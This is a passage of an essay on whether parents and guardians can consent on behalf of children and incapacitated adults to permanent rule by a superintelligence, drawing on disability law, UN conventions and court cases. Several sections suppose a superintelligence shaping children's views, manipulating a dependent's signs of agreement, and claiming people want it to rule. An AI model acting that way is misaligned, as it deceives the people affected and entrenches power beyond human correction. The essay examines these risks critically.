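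The accuracy a prediction needs to be useful is also harder to specify for children. A machine that is right 80% of the time about an adult's wishes is worth consulting, because the usual alternative is a relative who is right less often. For a child, the usual alternative is a judgment about her interests, and it is hard to say whether an 80% accurate prediction of her future opinion is better. That opinion may also change. She might oppose the ruler at eighteen, approve of it at forty and oppose it again at eighty, and predicting all three opinions correctly would not settle which one should guide her parents.

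Wilkinson and colleagues think such prediction is probably inappropriate for children who will never have capacity. A machine could extrapolate only from children without their impairments, whose values may develop quite differently, and nobody could check the result. Wilkinson and colleagues also consider the more modest task of predicting what a person will like or regret while still lacking capacity. That could help the woman's brother choose where she lives, but it would not amount to her consent.

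### Children raised by the ruler

Some decisions produce the preferences that later seem to justify them. Wilkinson and colleagues call a preference *self-reinforcing* if choosing A makes a person more likely to prefer A later, and choosing B makes them more likely to prefer B. A preference is *self-negating* if choosing either option makes the person more likely to prefer the other, as when people regret whichever option they took.

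Suppose that 90% of children raised under a superintelligence would be glad at eighteen that their parents had accepted it, while 80% of those raised without it would be glad that their parents had refused. A mother who asks only whether her daughter will endorse her choice would find that she probably will, whether the mother accepts or refuses. The ten-point difference is not a reason to accept, because the superintelligence can change the first figure. If it rewrote the school curriculum and approval rose to 99%, its prediction that a child would approve would become more accurate and the case for accepting would seem stronger, although the children might be no better off.

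A superintelligent authority could shape a child's views without lying to anyone. It could write her history lessons, recommend films and patiently help with her homework every evening. She might grow up sincerely regarding government by human beings as we regard surgery without anaesthetic. Rawls objected to producing religious belief by a psychological process and then relying on the convert's sincerity. The same objection applies to relying on hers.

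Every society shapes its children's values. Democracies teach children to value democracy, and religious parents usually hope that their children will keep the faith. If upbringing always discredited later approval, no adult's approval of anything would count. But a superintelligent ruler's influence would differ from ordinary upbringing in at least two relevant ways. Parents and schools compete with neighbours, books and relatives, whereas a superintelligence might control or outperform all of them. The ruler would also gain power from the approval it cultivated. Its influence would be less troubling if people independent of it ran the schools, and if children met adults who wanted to replace it and could argue well for doing so.

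To test for this effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as between young adults in a country that had tried a removable ruler for twenty years and those across the border. They would have to allow for families who had moved to live under the ruler or to escape it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with evidence about puberty blockers. If adolescents who take them are more likely to seek hormones later, the treatment may have influenced their identity, or doctors may have selected those whose identity was already settled. If the ruler governed the whole world, researchers could not make even this imperfect comparison, because no child would grow up anywhere else.

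Children might instead come to prefer whichever option their proxy rejected. Those who grow up safe and healthy under the superintelligence may romanticise elections, while those whose parents refused it may resent having diseases it could have cured. If preferences were self-negating in this way, a proxy who tried to minimise regret would have no good option. Predicted regret would still be worth knowing about, since regret is a kind of unhappiness, but the proxy could not use it to work out which choice the child would have made.

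### Extrapolated volition

A more ambitious idea is to ask what people would want if they were wiser. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky meant the process to be able to replace itself, because he did not want one generation's programmers to impose their values for ever. He later advised against trying anything so complicated with the first advanced AI.

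For a competent adult, the idea extends the familiar thought that a friend would not want the flat if she knew about the damp. The man with dementia is a harder case, because the AI must decide whether to start from the campaigner he was or the contented patient he is now. If it starts from the campaigner, it might find that he would still oppose the ruler after learning everything relevant, or that he would change his mind. Either finding would go beyond substituted judgment, which concerns what he would choose, not what a wiser version of him would choose.

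An infant wants milk, warmth and the people she knows, which gives the AI almost nothing to extrapolate from. If she knew more and thought faster, she would be somebody with a language, a culture and opinions, and the AI would have to imagine the upbringing that gave her these. If it imagined a childhood under its own government, it would get the self-reinforcing preferences again. Different childhoods would lead to different adults, some of whom would accept the AI's rule and some of whom would refuse it.

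Yudkowsky's proposal answers this sensibly by having the AI do less when the possible extrapolations vary widely. The infant's possible adult selves would probably agree that they wanted food, affection, health and an education. They would be much less likely to agree on a permanent ruler, and many might want to keep that choice for themselves. An AI that followed the proposal faithfully would therefore protect the infant and leave the constitutional question open. However, this result depends on the extrapolation being honest, which ordinary people could not check. A superintelligence would also have a conflict of interest in claiming that every infant would, on reflection, want it to rule permanently.

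For the woman with a profound intellectual disability, extrapolation faces the difficulty that New York's judges saw in *Storar*. If the AI imagines her understanding constitutions, it imagines a mind so unlike hers that the resulting opinion can hardly be called hers. Leaving her out of the extrapolation would avoid this, but her welfare would then count only as far as other people's extrapolated wishes included it. Most people probably would want her cared for, but she would depend on their goodwill and have no standing of her own.

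A third possibility is to extrapolate her preferences without changing the kind of mind she has. The AI could predict what she would enjoy if she had tried more foods, heard more music and met more carers. It could test some of these predictions by offering her those things and watching whether she smiled or turned away. Her brother could use the results to improve her daily life under any government, but they would give him no reason to think that she had accepted that government.

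## The dependent's own agreement, objection and supported decisions

When the woman with a profound intellectual disability turns away from a new carer, her brother learns something about what she likes. She is also objecting, and he has some reason to respond to that even if he is sure the carer would be good for her. Ethicists call a dependent's own agreement *assent*, which carries weight but is not legally valid consent. The rules on assent and objection are clearest for children.

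### Hearing a child

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form views a right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Governments must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but someone else still makes the decision.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12* (2009) interprets the article broadly and sets no minimum age. Officials should presume that a child can form a view and recognise that very young children express theirs through play, drawing and facial expressions. A child needs to understand a matter only well enough to form a view on it.

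The six-year-old has a good claim to be heard on a decision about superintelligent rule, though this is much weaker than a right to vote. A government trying to leave children out could point out that the convention's drafters included the words "affecting the child" to make clear that they intended no general political mandate. But the committee reads those words broadly, and permanent rule by a superintelligence would affect her for longer than it would affect most voters.

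She might say that she likes the AI that reads to her, or that she wants her mother to stay in charge. Her proxy should consider these views when negotiating how she will live, but neither is a view about whether a ruler should be permanent. If a 15-year-old objects to a permanent ruler and can explain why, that objection deserves much more weight. The committee also wants governments to hear children as groups, and encourages laws requiring courts and officials to explain how far they considered a child's views. By the same reasoning, a government that accepted a permanent ruler against the wishes of most 15-year-olds would at least owe them an explanation.

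### When a child must agree

American research rules sometimes require a child's agreement before research can go ahead. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), which covers studies that the US health department conducts or funds, parents give permission and the child gives assent. An ethics board decides whether the children are capable of assenting, based on their ages, maturity and psychological state. Assent means affirmative agreement, so researchers may not treat a child's silence as assent.

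One parent's permission can be enough for a child to join a study if the risk is minimal or the study may directly benefit the child. If the study is riskier and offers the child no direct benefit, both parents must normally agree. Under a similar rule, a mother could not accept a risky superintelligent ruler for her child if the father refused, unless the child stood to benefit directly.

The board can waive assent if the children are too limited to be consulted, or if the rules would let researchers waive an adult's consent in the same circumstances. It can also waive assent if the study offers a direct benefit that is important to the child's health or well-being and available nowhere else. A ten-year-old with leukaemia may therefore have to join a trial of the only promising drug even if he refuses.

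Supporters of superintelligent rule would probably rely on this last exception, since a superintelligence might offer cures that nobody else could. That is a fair argument for giving a reluctant child the cure, but it does little to support making the ruler permanent. The benefits and risks of such a study must compare at least as well for the child as those of the available alternatives, and a removable ruler with the same cure would be a better alternative. Permanent rule also differs from a trial, which ends and which participants can normally leave early.

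### Why an objection often counts for more

Under English law, researchers studying an adult who lacks capacity may not do anything to which the person appears to object, unless it is meant to protect the person from harm or relieve pain. The person's apparent willingness is not enough to permit the research, which must still meet the other safeguards in the Mental Capacity Act.

One reason is that dependents often agree just to please people, which can make their resistance much more informative than their agreement. Suppose the woman would like half of what visitors propose, and she goes along with 95% of the proposals she would like and 80% of those she would dislike. If she goes along with a proposal, the chance that she would like it rises only from 50% to about 54%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54. If she resists, the chance that she would dislike it rises from 50% to 80%, since 0.20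 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80.

A person who agrees to a procedure gives something up, and normally needs some understanding of what that is. But a person can object to being held down without understanding anything about the procedure. Overriding an objection may also require force or cause fear, which are harms in themselves, as the Massachusetts court recognised when it considered chemotherapy for Joseph Saikewicz.

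An objection still should not be a veto. Small children object to vaccinations and to having their teeth brushed, and a good parent doesn't always give in. So it matters whether the objection is sustained. If a boy screams at a needle but is cheerful five minutes later, he probably objected to the needle rather than the treatment. If he still refuses a month later, after people he trusts have explained the treatment and tried to make it easier, his proxy needs a much better reason to continue.

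### Replacing guardians with support

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a more radical approach to disabled adults. Under Article 12, they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and governments must provide the support they need to exercise it. *Supported decision-making* is help that lets a disabled person make and express a decision, instead of having someone else decide for them. A supporter might use pictures to explain a tenancy, or interpret the gestures of someone who does not speak.

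The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) separates legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. The committee holds that weak decision-making skills never justify removing legal capacity. It tells governments to abolish substitute decision-making, and does not accept offering support while keeping guardianship.

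In 2014 the committee defined substitute decision-making by three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and decisions follow the person's supposed objective best interests instead of their own will and preferences. The definition required all three features until the committee's *General comment No. 1 Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", which made any one of them enough.

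The one-word correction greatly widens the committee's objection. Suppose a court appoints the daughter of the man with dementia as his guardian, against his will, and orders her to choose as he would have chosen. The original wording did not cover this case, because she is not deciding by his best interests. The corrected wording does, so the committee also objects to substituted judgment when a court imposes the person who exercises it.

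Support must be available however great a person's needs are, even if very few people understand how the person communicates. The person can refuse, change or end the support at any time. Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who does not follow the person's wishes. The committee also wants protection against undue influence, but insists that disabled people keep the right to take risks and make mistakes.

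On this view, governments must not let substitute decision-makers consent to an adult's medical treatment. If the same rule applied to choosing a ruler, the man's daughter could not accept one for him, nor could the woman's brother for her. The six-year-old's position would be different, because under the disability convention a child's best interests remain a primary consideration, and disabled children's wishes should receive the same respect as other children's.

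### The best interpretation

When nobody can work out what an adult wants, even after a serious effort, the committee calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the best interpretation cannot mean the true one, because interpreting people often changes what they want.

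In one of Skowron's examples, a man asks his friend what he would like to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man mentions that they haven't had fish for a while, and the friend says that fish would be perfect. The friend formed this preference during the conversation, partly because of how the man tried to discover it. It would be strange to insist that he had wanted fish all along.

This is harmless at dinner, but Skowron also describes a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure?" whenever a disabled person does something independent, and never when the person does something that increases their dependence. After some years the person may lose the wish to be independent. The carer can then truthfully report that the person does not want independence, but being true is not enough to make this the best interpretation.

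Skowron therefore wants to judge an interpretation by how the interpreter reached it as well as by its accuracy. An interpretation that depends on abuse or deception fails because it violates the person's other rights under the convention. Interpreters can also use those rights as a starting point. For example, they may presume that someone would like the chance of a paid job, provided they try to give the person an opportunity to show otherwise.

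This standard differs from best interests, though one might worry that the two are the same. Skowron allows ideas about a person's good to influence the conversation, but not to dictate its result. A supporter may urge a man who has stopped eating to eat, but may not simply announce that he "really" wants to. The difference becomes small when the person cannot answer.

Skowron is most persuasive about cases in which a person's own wishes conflict. Gary, who has a severe learning disability, enjoys his life but is terrified of hospitals. He probably has pneumonia and needs hospital treatment. Even with help, he may be unable to reconcile his wish to live with his wish to stay out of hospital. Someone else may have to choose, and Skowron says that person should admit to having chosen rather than claim to have found Gary's authentic wish.

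### Governments that keep guardianship

Many governments do not accept that the convention abolishes guardianship. When Australia ratified it in 2008, it declared that the convention allows substituted decisions as a last resort and subject to safeguards (Dutch Treaty Database, *Convention on the rights of persons with disabilities*). Several other countries made similar declarations (Australian Law Reform Commission, *Supported and substitute decision making*). Canada reserved the right to continue such arrangements if Article 12 turned out to forbid them (*Reservations and Declarations*). Some scholars agree that the convention allows substituted decisions. *Introduction and background* treats the convention's rights as indivisible and concludes that Article 12 may even require a substitute to decide in cases of last resort.

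The treaty's wording partly supports them. The International Disability Alliance's *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025) reprints Article 12, which says that measures relating to legal capacity must be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, last for the shortest time possible, and be reviewed regularly by a competent, independent and impartial body. The time limit makes more sense for guardianship than for support that a person can end at will.

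The disagreement between the committee and Australia and Canada hardly matters for an irrevocable grant of authority. If the committee is right, no proxy can make the grant for a disabled adult. If Australia and Canada are right, a proxy may sometimes decide, but a permanent measure would not be limited to the shortest time possible, and regular review would be pointless if the reviewers could not change anything.

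The committee maintained its position in its *Concluding observations on the initial report of Finland* (2025). It was concerned that many disabled people were under guardianship. Finland already had a supported decision-making service, but the committee found its scope limited and unclear, and said that local guidelines could restrict access. It told Finland to eliminate every form of substitute decision-making and to require disabled people's own free and informed consent for all medical treatment. The International Disability Alliance lists similar recommendations that the committee made to Canada and Viet Nam that year.

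The demand for personal consent is hard to accept literally. The woman cannot give informed consent to dental surgery, but she should still have her abscess treated. The committee could reply that a supporter should act on the best interpretation of her wishes, which surely include an end to the pain. That seems right, but someone else is then deciding what her behaviour implies. The committee's approach most helps people with milder impairments, who could often decide for themselves if someone helped them.

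### Someone with no view on government

When a person has never considered a question, supporters usually look to the person's wider values. The disability scholars Anna Arstein-Kerslake and Eilionóir Flynn, whom Skowron discusses, think supporters can always gain some understanding of these values. Mary Donnelly, a critic, answers that we cannot know some things about other people, and that the best-interpretation standard makes no allowance for this.

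Donnelly is surely right about the woman when it comes to constitutions. Several kinds of government could give her the care and music she likes, so a supporter who said she favoured one of them would be making it up.

Support can still give her a say over the government decisions that directly affect her. If the new authority proposes that machines should wash and dress her, her brother can ask for a trial. For several weeks, a machine would help on some mornings and a person on others, while people who know her watch how she reacts. The result would be her own choice in a meaningful sense, though only about washing and dressing.

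Her brother might also borrow Skowron's idea of starting from her rights, and presume that she wants the protections everyone else has, including an independent body to hear complaints about her treatment. But Skowron allows such presumptions only if the interpreter tries to give the person a chance to rebut them. His sister can show that she dislikes a machine, but she has no way to show that she would rather do without independent review. If her brother insists on review, he should say that he is protecting her and not claim to be reporting her opinion.

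### An AI as the supporter

Many people need support in making decisions more than they need a proxy, and AI could help them. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) argue that enthusiasm for predicting what incapacitated patients want should not lead developers to neglect tools that help people state their choices before they lose capacity. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when important decisions arise, and many have left no instructions.

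Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for preferring a stated choice to a prediction. The stated choice is better evidence, because the person actually formed and expressed the preference. Stating a choice is also an act, so a person who writes that they refuse a ventilator has refused it. Funer and Hempeler cite Buchanan and Brock, who hold that an advance directive exercises a person's authority as well as revealing what the person wants.

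Some useful tools already exist. One app simulates future states of health so that people can think about which they would accept. Language models can rewrite medical information for a particular reader in seconds. Even a preference predictor could help, if people used it to see what similar people tend to choose and then said whether they agreed. But earlier efforts to promote advance planning have had mixed results, partly because few people took part, and better software will not make people want to discuss their own deaths.

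An AI could help someone who has just learned that she has dementia decide what she thinks of superintelligent rule. It could explain the proposal in short sentences, describe an ordinary week under it, record her answer and ask again next month. It could do the same for a man with a mild intellectual disability, who might then need no proxy. It would help much less when a brother is deciding for a sister who cannot follow even the simplest explanation.

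Funer and Hempeler warn that such systems may nudge people towards certain answers, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or invent facts. These faults would be especially serious if the superintelligence were explaining its own proposal. The disability committee identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between a person and their supporter. A superintelligence might unduly influence someone without leaving the signs that a clumsy relative probably would.

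### Asking someone you can predict

The short online essay *Consent across power differentials* explains why good intentions would not remove this problem. Someone who has a great deal of control over another person, and wants to respect their wishes, can still manipulate any indicator of those wishes, even by accident. For example, an experienced babysitter may know what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings, so by choosing the setting the babysitter largely determines what the child asks for.

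A superintelligence might be able to predict the six-year-old far better than that. Suppose it sincerely wants to know whether she approves of its rule. She will say yes if it asks just after she has heard a story about a kind robot, and no if it asks while she is missing her grandmother. It knows this beforehand, so it cannot ask her anything without in effect choosing her answer. It could pick the moment at random, but it would still have chosen the wording and who asks.

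In the worked example, the woman went along with 95% of the proposals she would like and 80% of those she would dislike. If the AI became so good at presenting proposals that she went along with 95% of both kinds, the chance that she would like a given proposal would be 50% whether she agreed or resisted, and her brother could learn nothing about her preferences from either response. The AI might bring this about by trying to keep her calm, which most people would call good care.

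Human carers also manipulate dependents, sometimes cruelly, and an honest AI might protect the woman from them. Skowron's approach handles this better than a ban on influence would, because its test is whether the influence was abusive or deceptive. But someone must be able to check, as parents can when they come home and ask their child what the babysitter did.

The essay suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, though it says the difference probably can't be removed completely. Even a partial reduction would help. People independent of the superintelligence could write the explanation, choose when to give it and record the answers. The ruler should not also run the service that speaks for dependents. The disability committee similarly objects to institutions whose directors hold their residents' legal capacity,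 because the institution then has all the power over them.

The essay also warns against treating consent as a single round of questions before acting. A dependent needs room to change her mind and to notice things she could not have anticipated. For the six-year-old, this means asking again as she grows up and giving her answers more weight each time. What she said at six about the robot in the story should not count against her at sixteen.

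The man with dementia campaigned against unelected power, but he may appear to have changed his mind, because he now smiles whenever his AI companion speaks. His daughter need not take the companion away to honour his politics, and she should not treat the smile as a political conversion, since enjoying company is different from accepting a ruler. She would face a conflict only if he had to accept the ruler to keep the companion. Then, as with Gary, she would have to choose and admit that she had done so.

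The woman may object most clearly after the new arrangement has begun. Suppose she stops eating when a machine brings her meals. Her brother tries other times and other food, but she eats only when a person serves her. He could reasonably call this a sustained objection to the machine. The superintelligence could send a person instead, or it could adjust the machine's voice and movements until she ate. The adjustment might make her comfortable or only teach her to stop resisting, and she could look equally calm either way. Telling the difference would require someone who knows her well, does not answer to the superintelligence and visits more than twice a year.

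## Votes and other decisions a proxy may not make

English law lets other people choose the woman's home, carers and dental treatment, but nobody can consent to marriage or vote on her behalf, however well they know her. If accepting a permanent ruler is more like voting than like dental treatment, her brother cannot do it for her, and he doesn't need to work out whether it would be good for her. Courts and legislatures have also barred proxies from some decisions because nobody could undo them, and from others because they would give up a legal claim that the dependent may need later.

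### Acts that only the person can do

Section 27 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, as originally passed, lists family decisions that nobody may make for a person who lacks capacity. They include consenting to marriage, sexual relations and the adoption of the person's child. Section 29 adds voting in a referendum or an election for any public office, and neither section makes an exception based on the proxy's devotion or the quality of the result.

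A person's own agreement is a large part of what makes marriage or sex acceptable. If a woman's brother consented on her behalf to a man having sex with her, it would still be an assault. Surgery for a dental abscess is different, because it cures her whoever signs the consent form.

A decision that a proxy may not make can sometimes be made lawfully without consent. When a birth parent lacks the capacity to consent to an adoption, a court can dispense with the parent's consent under adoption law, and nobody claims that the parent agreed. A government could likewise pass a law putting dependents under a new ruler, but it could not claim that they had consented.

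If the United Kingdom held a referendum on accepting a superintelligence, section 29 would stop the daughter from voting on her father's behalf. If the government instead posted a consent form to every adult, the section would not literally apply. But it would be very strange for the law to forbid her to choose his local councillor, who normally serves four years, yet allow her to accept a permanent ruler on his behalf.

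A good reason for treating voting differently, as section 29 does, is that each elector gets one vote, so a person who also votes for somebody else has twice the usual influence. The same reason applies to consent forms if the government intends to count them, but not if a daughter is only asked what care her father needs under the new ruler, which she is well placed to answer.

### Extra votes for parents

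Election law doesn't let parents vote on their children's behalf. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents cast their children's votes until the children came of age, because he worried that older voters would dominate politics in countries with few births. Hungary's governing party suggested giving mothers an extra vote while it was drafting a new constitution in 2011, but dropped the idea.

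There is a reasonable case for letting parents vote on behalf of their children. A six-year-old can expect to live with today's decisions on schools and debt for longer than any voter. If she inherits a house, the law recognizes her ownership and a trustee manages the house for her. Her parents could perhaps cast a vote for her in the same way.

If parents could vote on their children's behalf in a world referendum on superintelligent rule, those votes would be almost 30% of the total, since children make up 2,413 million of the world's 8,162 million people. Suppose that two billion adults have children under 18 and that 60% of them would accept the ruler, perhaps because it promises cures for childhood diseases. Suppose also that 44% of the other 3,749 million adults would accept it. With one vote per adult, the ruler gets 49.6% and loses. If accepting and refusing parents have the same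 number of children on average, the children's votes raise its share to 52.7%, and it wins.

Each parent's opinion has counted for about 2.2 votes on average, and no child's opinion has affected this result. In an ordinary election this may be an acceptable way to give children's interests more weight, and a child whose mother voted badly can vote the other way at eighteen. But if the ruler is permanent, adults will have used the child's vote when she was six to ensure that she never votes on this question herself. Demeny wanted to give the young more influence over their future, so his argument gives little support to proxy votes for a permanent ruler and more to proxy votes on a removable one.

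### Surrogate voters for disabled adults

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed that when adults with severe cognitive disabilities cannot form a view about candidates, their guardians should be allowed to vote on their behalf and in their interests, as they already sign contracts and manage property. Otherwise, she argues, a large group of citizens do not count. She also argues that we cannot exclude them for lacking political judgment, because we let people vote who defer to others or know nothing about the candidates.

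Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that people with the most radical impairments, who lack self-consciousness and practical reason, cannot vote at all, which is different from voting badly. They accept that many others can vote with help. On their account, a vote expresses a judgment as well as a preference. A surrogate can judge which party would serve the person's interests, but that judgment is the surrogate's.

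They add that the right to vote includes the right to vote foolishly. A competent adult may vote for a charming candidate who plans to close her day centre. A surrogate who did this for a disabled woman would fail in his duty to her, so he cannot exercise for her the same right other citizens have.

The proposal looks weakest when Nussbaum extends it to juries. Surrogate jurors would have to use their own judgment, and Nussbaum concedes that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless, but she thinks it matters that the person's name is in the pool. Wasserman and McMahan think it would be more respectful to call the next name on the list.

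The woman in our example may well be more capable than the people they describe, since she trusts some people and fears others. But she has never had a political opinion, so their argument about voting applies to her too. If her brother voted on her behalf to accept a superintelligence, he would be casting a second vote for his own opinion.

Wasserman and McMahan also compare disabled adults with children. An ordinary 12-year-old has, if anything, a stronger claim to take part in politics than an adult with a radical impairment, yet no country gives 12-year-olds surrogate voters, and hardly anyone thinks this insults their dignity. Children will get the vote later, but Wasserman and McMahan deny that this justifies treating the two groups differently, because nobody would think a 30-year-old's rights were secure if she had to wait until she was 50 to vote.

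This comparison seems unfair. The 30-year-old can already vote competently, so making her wait serves no purpose, whereas the child waits until she is likely to be able to. Most people probably tolerate children's exclusion partly because it ends. Accepting a permanent ruler while the child is six would remove much of what makes her exclusion tolerable.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Wasserman and McMahan discuss, offer a more candid version of Nussbaum's idea. They would have trustees represent citizens who cannot assess their own interests, but they call this an exclusion from the vote and accept that it may carry some stigma. Such a trustee could be very useful to the woman, because he could argue for better care under any government and go to court if the machines frightened her, without claiming that she had voted for the machines.

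### Disabled people's own votes

Hungary's constitution used to take the vote from everyone under guardianship. Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression and was under partial guardianship, could not vote in the 2006 parliamentary election. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may aim to limit voting to people who can assess the consequences of their decisions. But it held that Hungary could not take away Kiss's vote without a judge assessing him individually.

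The UN committee went further in *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), a case brought by six Hungarians with intellectual disabilities. Hungary had by then moved to individual assessments, and the committee said that these discriminate too, because a disabled person has to pass a test that nobody else takes.

The European court did not follow the committee. In *Caamaño Valle v. Spain* (2021), a mother had asked a Spanish court to keep her disabled daughter under parental authority at eighteen but let her keep the right to vote. The judge examined the daughter, found that she did not understand elections and was easily influenced, and removed that right. The European court upheld the decision by six votes to one. Spain had already restored the vote to all disabled citizens in 2018.

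The two bodies disagree about who may vote, but neither allowed a guardian to vote on someone else's behalf. English law is similar. Since 2006, lack of mental capacity has not been a legal bar to voting, so the man with dementia may vote if he can still make a choice, but nobody may choose for him if he can't.

If the committee's view governed a referendum on superintelligent rule, there would be a real risk that helpers could steer some people who did not understand the question, particularly in care homes. But people with dementia make up only about 1% of the world's adults, so their votes are a much smaller concern than the 2.4 billion that parents would cast for their children.

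### Operations that nobody can reverse

A proxy may not vote on someone's behalf because a vote is meant to express the voter's own choice. Proxies routinely consent to medical procedures, but judges have restricted proxy consent to sterilisation because of the harm a wrong decision would cause.

In the Canadian case *Re Eve* (1986), "Eve" was a woman in her twenties with an intellectual disability and great difficulty expressing herself. She had become close to a male student at her school. Her widowed mother, who was nearly sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she herself would have to raise the baby. The mother asked the courts to authorise Eve's sterilisation.

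The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously refused to authorise Eve's sterilisation. Justice La Forest reasoned that a non-therapeutic sterilisation certainly damages the body and gravely intrudes on a person's rights, while its benefits are highly questionable. He concluded that nobody could ever safely determine that it was for the person's benefit. He also rejected substituted judgment, because any claim about what Eve would have chosen was speculation. Alberta and British Columbia had earlier sterilised people under eugenic laws for decades, as Virginia did after *Buck v. Bell*.

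Britain's highest court disagreed the following year and authorised the sterilisation of a 17-year-old girl in *Re B*. Lord Hailsham thought a total ban contradicted the principle that the dependent's welfare comes first. A rule made with other people in mind would deny the operation to a girl for whom it really was best.

In *Marion's Case* (1992), the High Court of Australia took a position between the Canadian and British courts. "Marion" was a 14-year-old with an intellectual disability, severe deafness and epilepsy, whose parents wanted surgeons to remove her womb and ovaries. The majority held that parents cannot authorise a non-therapeutic sterilisation by themselves, but that a court may do so as a last resort. Their main reasons were that there is a significant risk of a wrong decision, either about what is best for the child or about whether she will one day be able to decide, and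 that the consequences of a mistake are particularly grave. They also noted that parents who care for a disabled child have interests that may conflict with the child's. The Family Court later authorised Marion's operation.

Parents choose a child's first language and have her tonsils removed without asking a judge, so irreversibility alone cannot explain these rulings. Sterilisation also takes away something important that the person may later want, and it can make life easier for the people who choose it. An irrevocable grant of authority has all three features. The child may later want a different government, and the father who accepts the ruler may be hoping for a cure.

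If applied to the grant, *Re Eve* would forbid a proxy to make it. *Marion's Case* leaves slightly more room, because a court could consider the grant. But the judge would be one of the ruler's subjects, and would have no expert evidence comparable to what doctors give about sterilisation. The judge could also authorise the grant only as a last resort, and so would have to refuse if a removable ruler would do.

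A supporter of the grant could point out that neither case restricts *therapeutic* operations. Surgeons may remove a cancerous womb even though this leaves the patient sterile, and rule by a superintelligence might similarly be the only way to avert some approaching catastrophe. This is a serious reply, but the exception covers sterility as a by-product of treatment. If the superintelligence could avert the catastrophe and still be removable afterwards, its permanence would be an added condition rather than a by-product.

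Making the ruler permanent might conceivably be part of the solution, for instance if rival powers would fight over any mechanism for removing the ruler. A court could take that possibility seriously if people independent of the ruler showed it to be true, but it should not rely on the ruler's own testimony.

The US Supreme Court expressed a related limit in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had taken her nine-year-old niece and ward to offer religious magazines on a street corner. The court upheld her conviction under a child labour law, saying that parents may be free to become martyrs but may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose for themselves.

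In Prince v. Massachusetts (1944), the US Supreme Court said that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves, but not of their children. That language was much grander than the case warranted. Betty, the child involved, was standing about twenty feet from her aunt, and Justice Murphy, who dissented, saw no evidence that she was in danger. The principle is still sound, and it restrains both zealots who reject a superintelligence's authority and zealots who welcome it. A father who would rather die than obey a machine may refuse its medicine for himself, but not for his dying daughter. A father who believes that human self-government has had its day may give up his own share in it, but he should not give up his daughter's.

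### Signing away a child's claims

American parents often sign forms that release a ski club or trampoline park from liability for any injury their child might suffer there. When courts decide whether these forms bind the child, they are in effect deciding how much of the child's future protection a parent may trade for something the child wants now.

In *Cooper v. Aspen Skiing Co* (2002), the Colorado Supreme Court held that David Cooper, a 17-year-old ski racer, could bring a claim despite a release his mother had signed. He had lost his sight after hitting a tree on a course his coach had set. Colorado parents cannot settle a child's claim on their own authority after an injury, so the court saw little sense in letting them give it up beforehand, when the result for the child would be the same. Without a claim, he might be left with nothing if his parents were unable or unwilling to look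 after him.

His mother had also agreed to indemnify the club by repaying anything it had to pay her son. The court struck out this agreement because it created an unacceptable conflict of interest, since he could have enforced his rights only at her expense. A ruler could create the same conflict by giving families a larger income on condition that their children never challenge the ruler.

The court acknowledged that Colorado's legislature could decide the question differently, and within a year the legislature did. The statute, which Justia dates to 14 May 2003, cites the ruling by case number and rejects it. According to the text on FindLaw, legislators feared that organisations would stop offering activities to children if they had no protection from lawsuits. They also thought that an informed parent's choice deserved the same respect as a choice about schooling or religion. Parents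 in Colorado may now waive a child's claim for negligence, but not for gross negligence, recklessness or wilful harm. The Alaska Legislature considered a bill that responded to *Cooper* in similar terms. Florida's highest court rejected a parent's release in *Kirton v. Fields*, but the state later let parents waive claims arising from an activity's inherent risks.

In *Zivich v. Mentor Soccer Club, Inc.* (1998), the Supreme Court of Ohio enforced a liability release that a mother had signed for her seven-year-old son, without waiting for a statute on the point. Bryan Zivich had celebrated winning a practice match by swinging on an unanchored goal, which fell on him and broke his collarbone and three ribs. The court held that a child cannot cancel such an agreement later.

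The Ohio court likened her decision to consenting to surgery, where a parent weighs a risk to the child's body against a benefit. It saw no reason to suspect her motives. A parent who signs before an injury gains no money and will have to pay the medical bills if something goes wrong. She is also under much less pressure than a parent with an injured child and a settlement offer. The club also depended on volunteers, who might quit if they risked losing their savings in a lawsuit.

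Most of this reasoning, though attractive for children's soccer, does not apply to a parent who wants to accept a ruler for her child. It is still the best support American law offers her. Bryan's mother shifted the cost of an injury onto herself and her husband, who would be there to pay it. A parent who accepts a permanent ruler leaves her child to bear the risk in old age, when the parent will probably be dead. A superintelligence also differs from a volunteer coach, who could lose a house. It would have more control over the risks than anyone else, and New Jersey's judges gave such control as a reason for refusing to let a commercial skate park rely on a parent's release.

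The same rule can apply to disabled adults. The Florida Supreme Court cites a Tennessee case, *Childress v. Madison County*, in which a mother's release did not bind her 20-year-old son, who had an intellectual disability and was hurt in a YMCA pool while training for the Special Olympics.

### Choosing a forum

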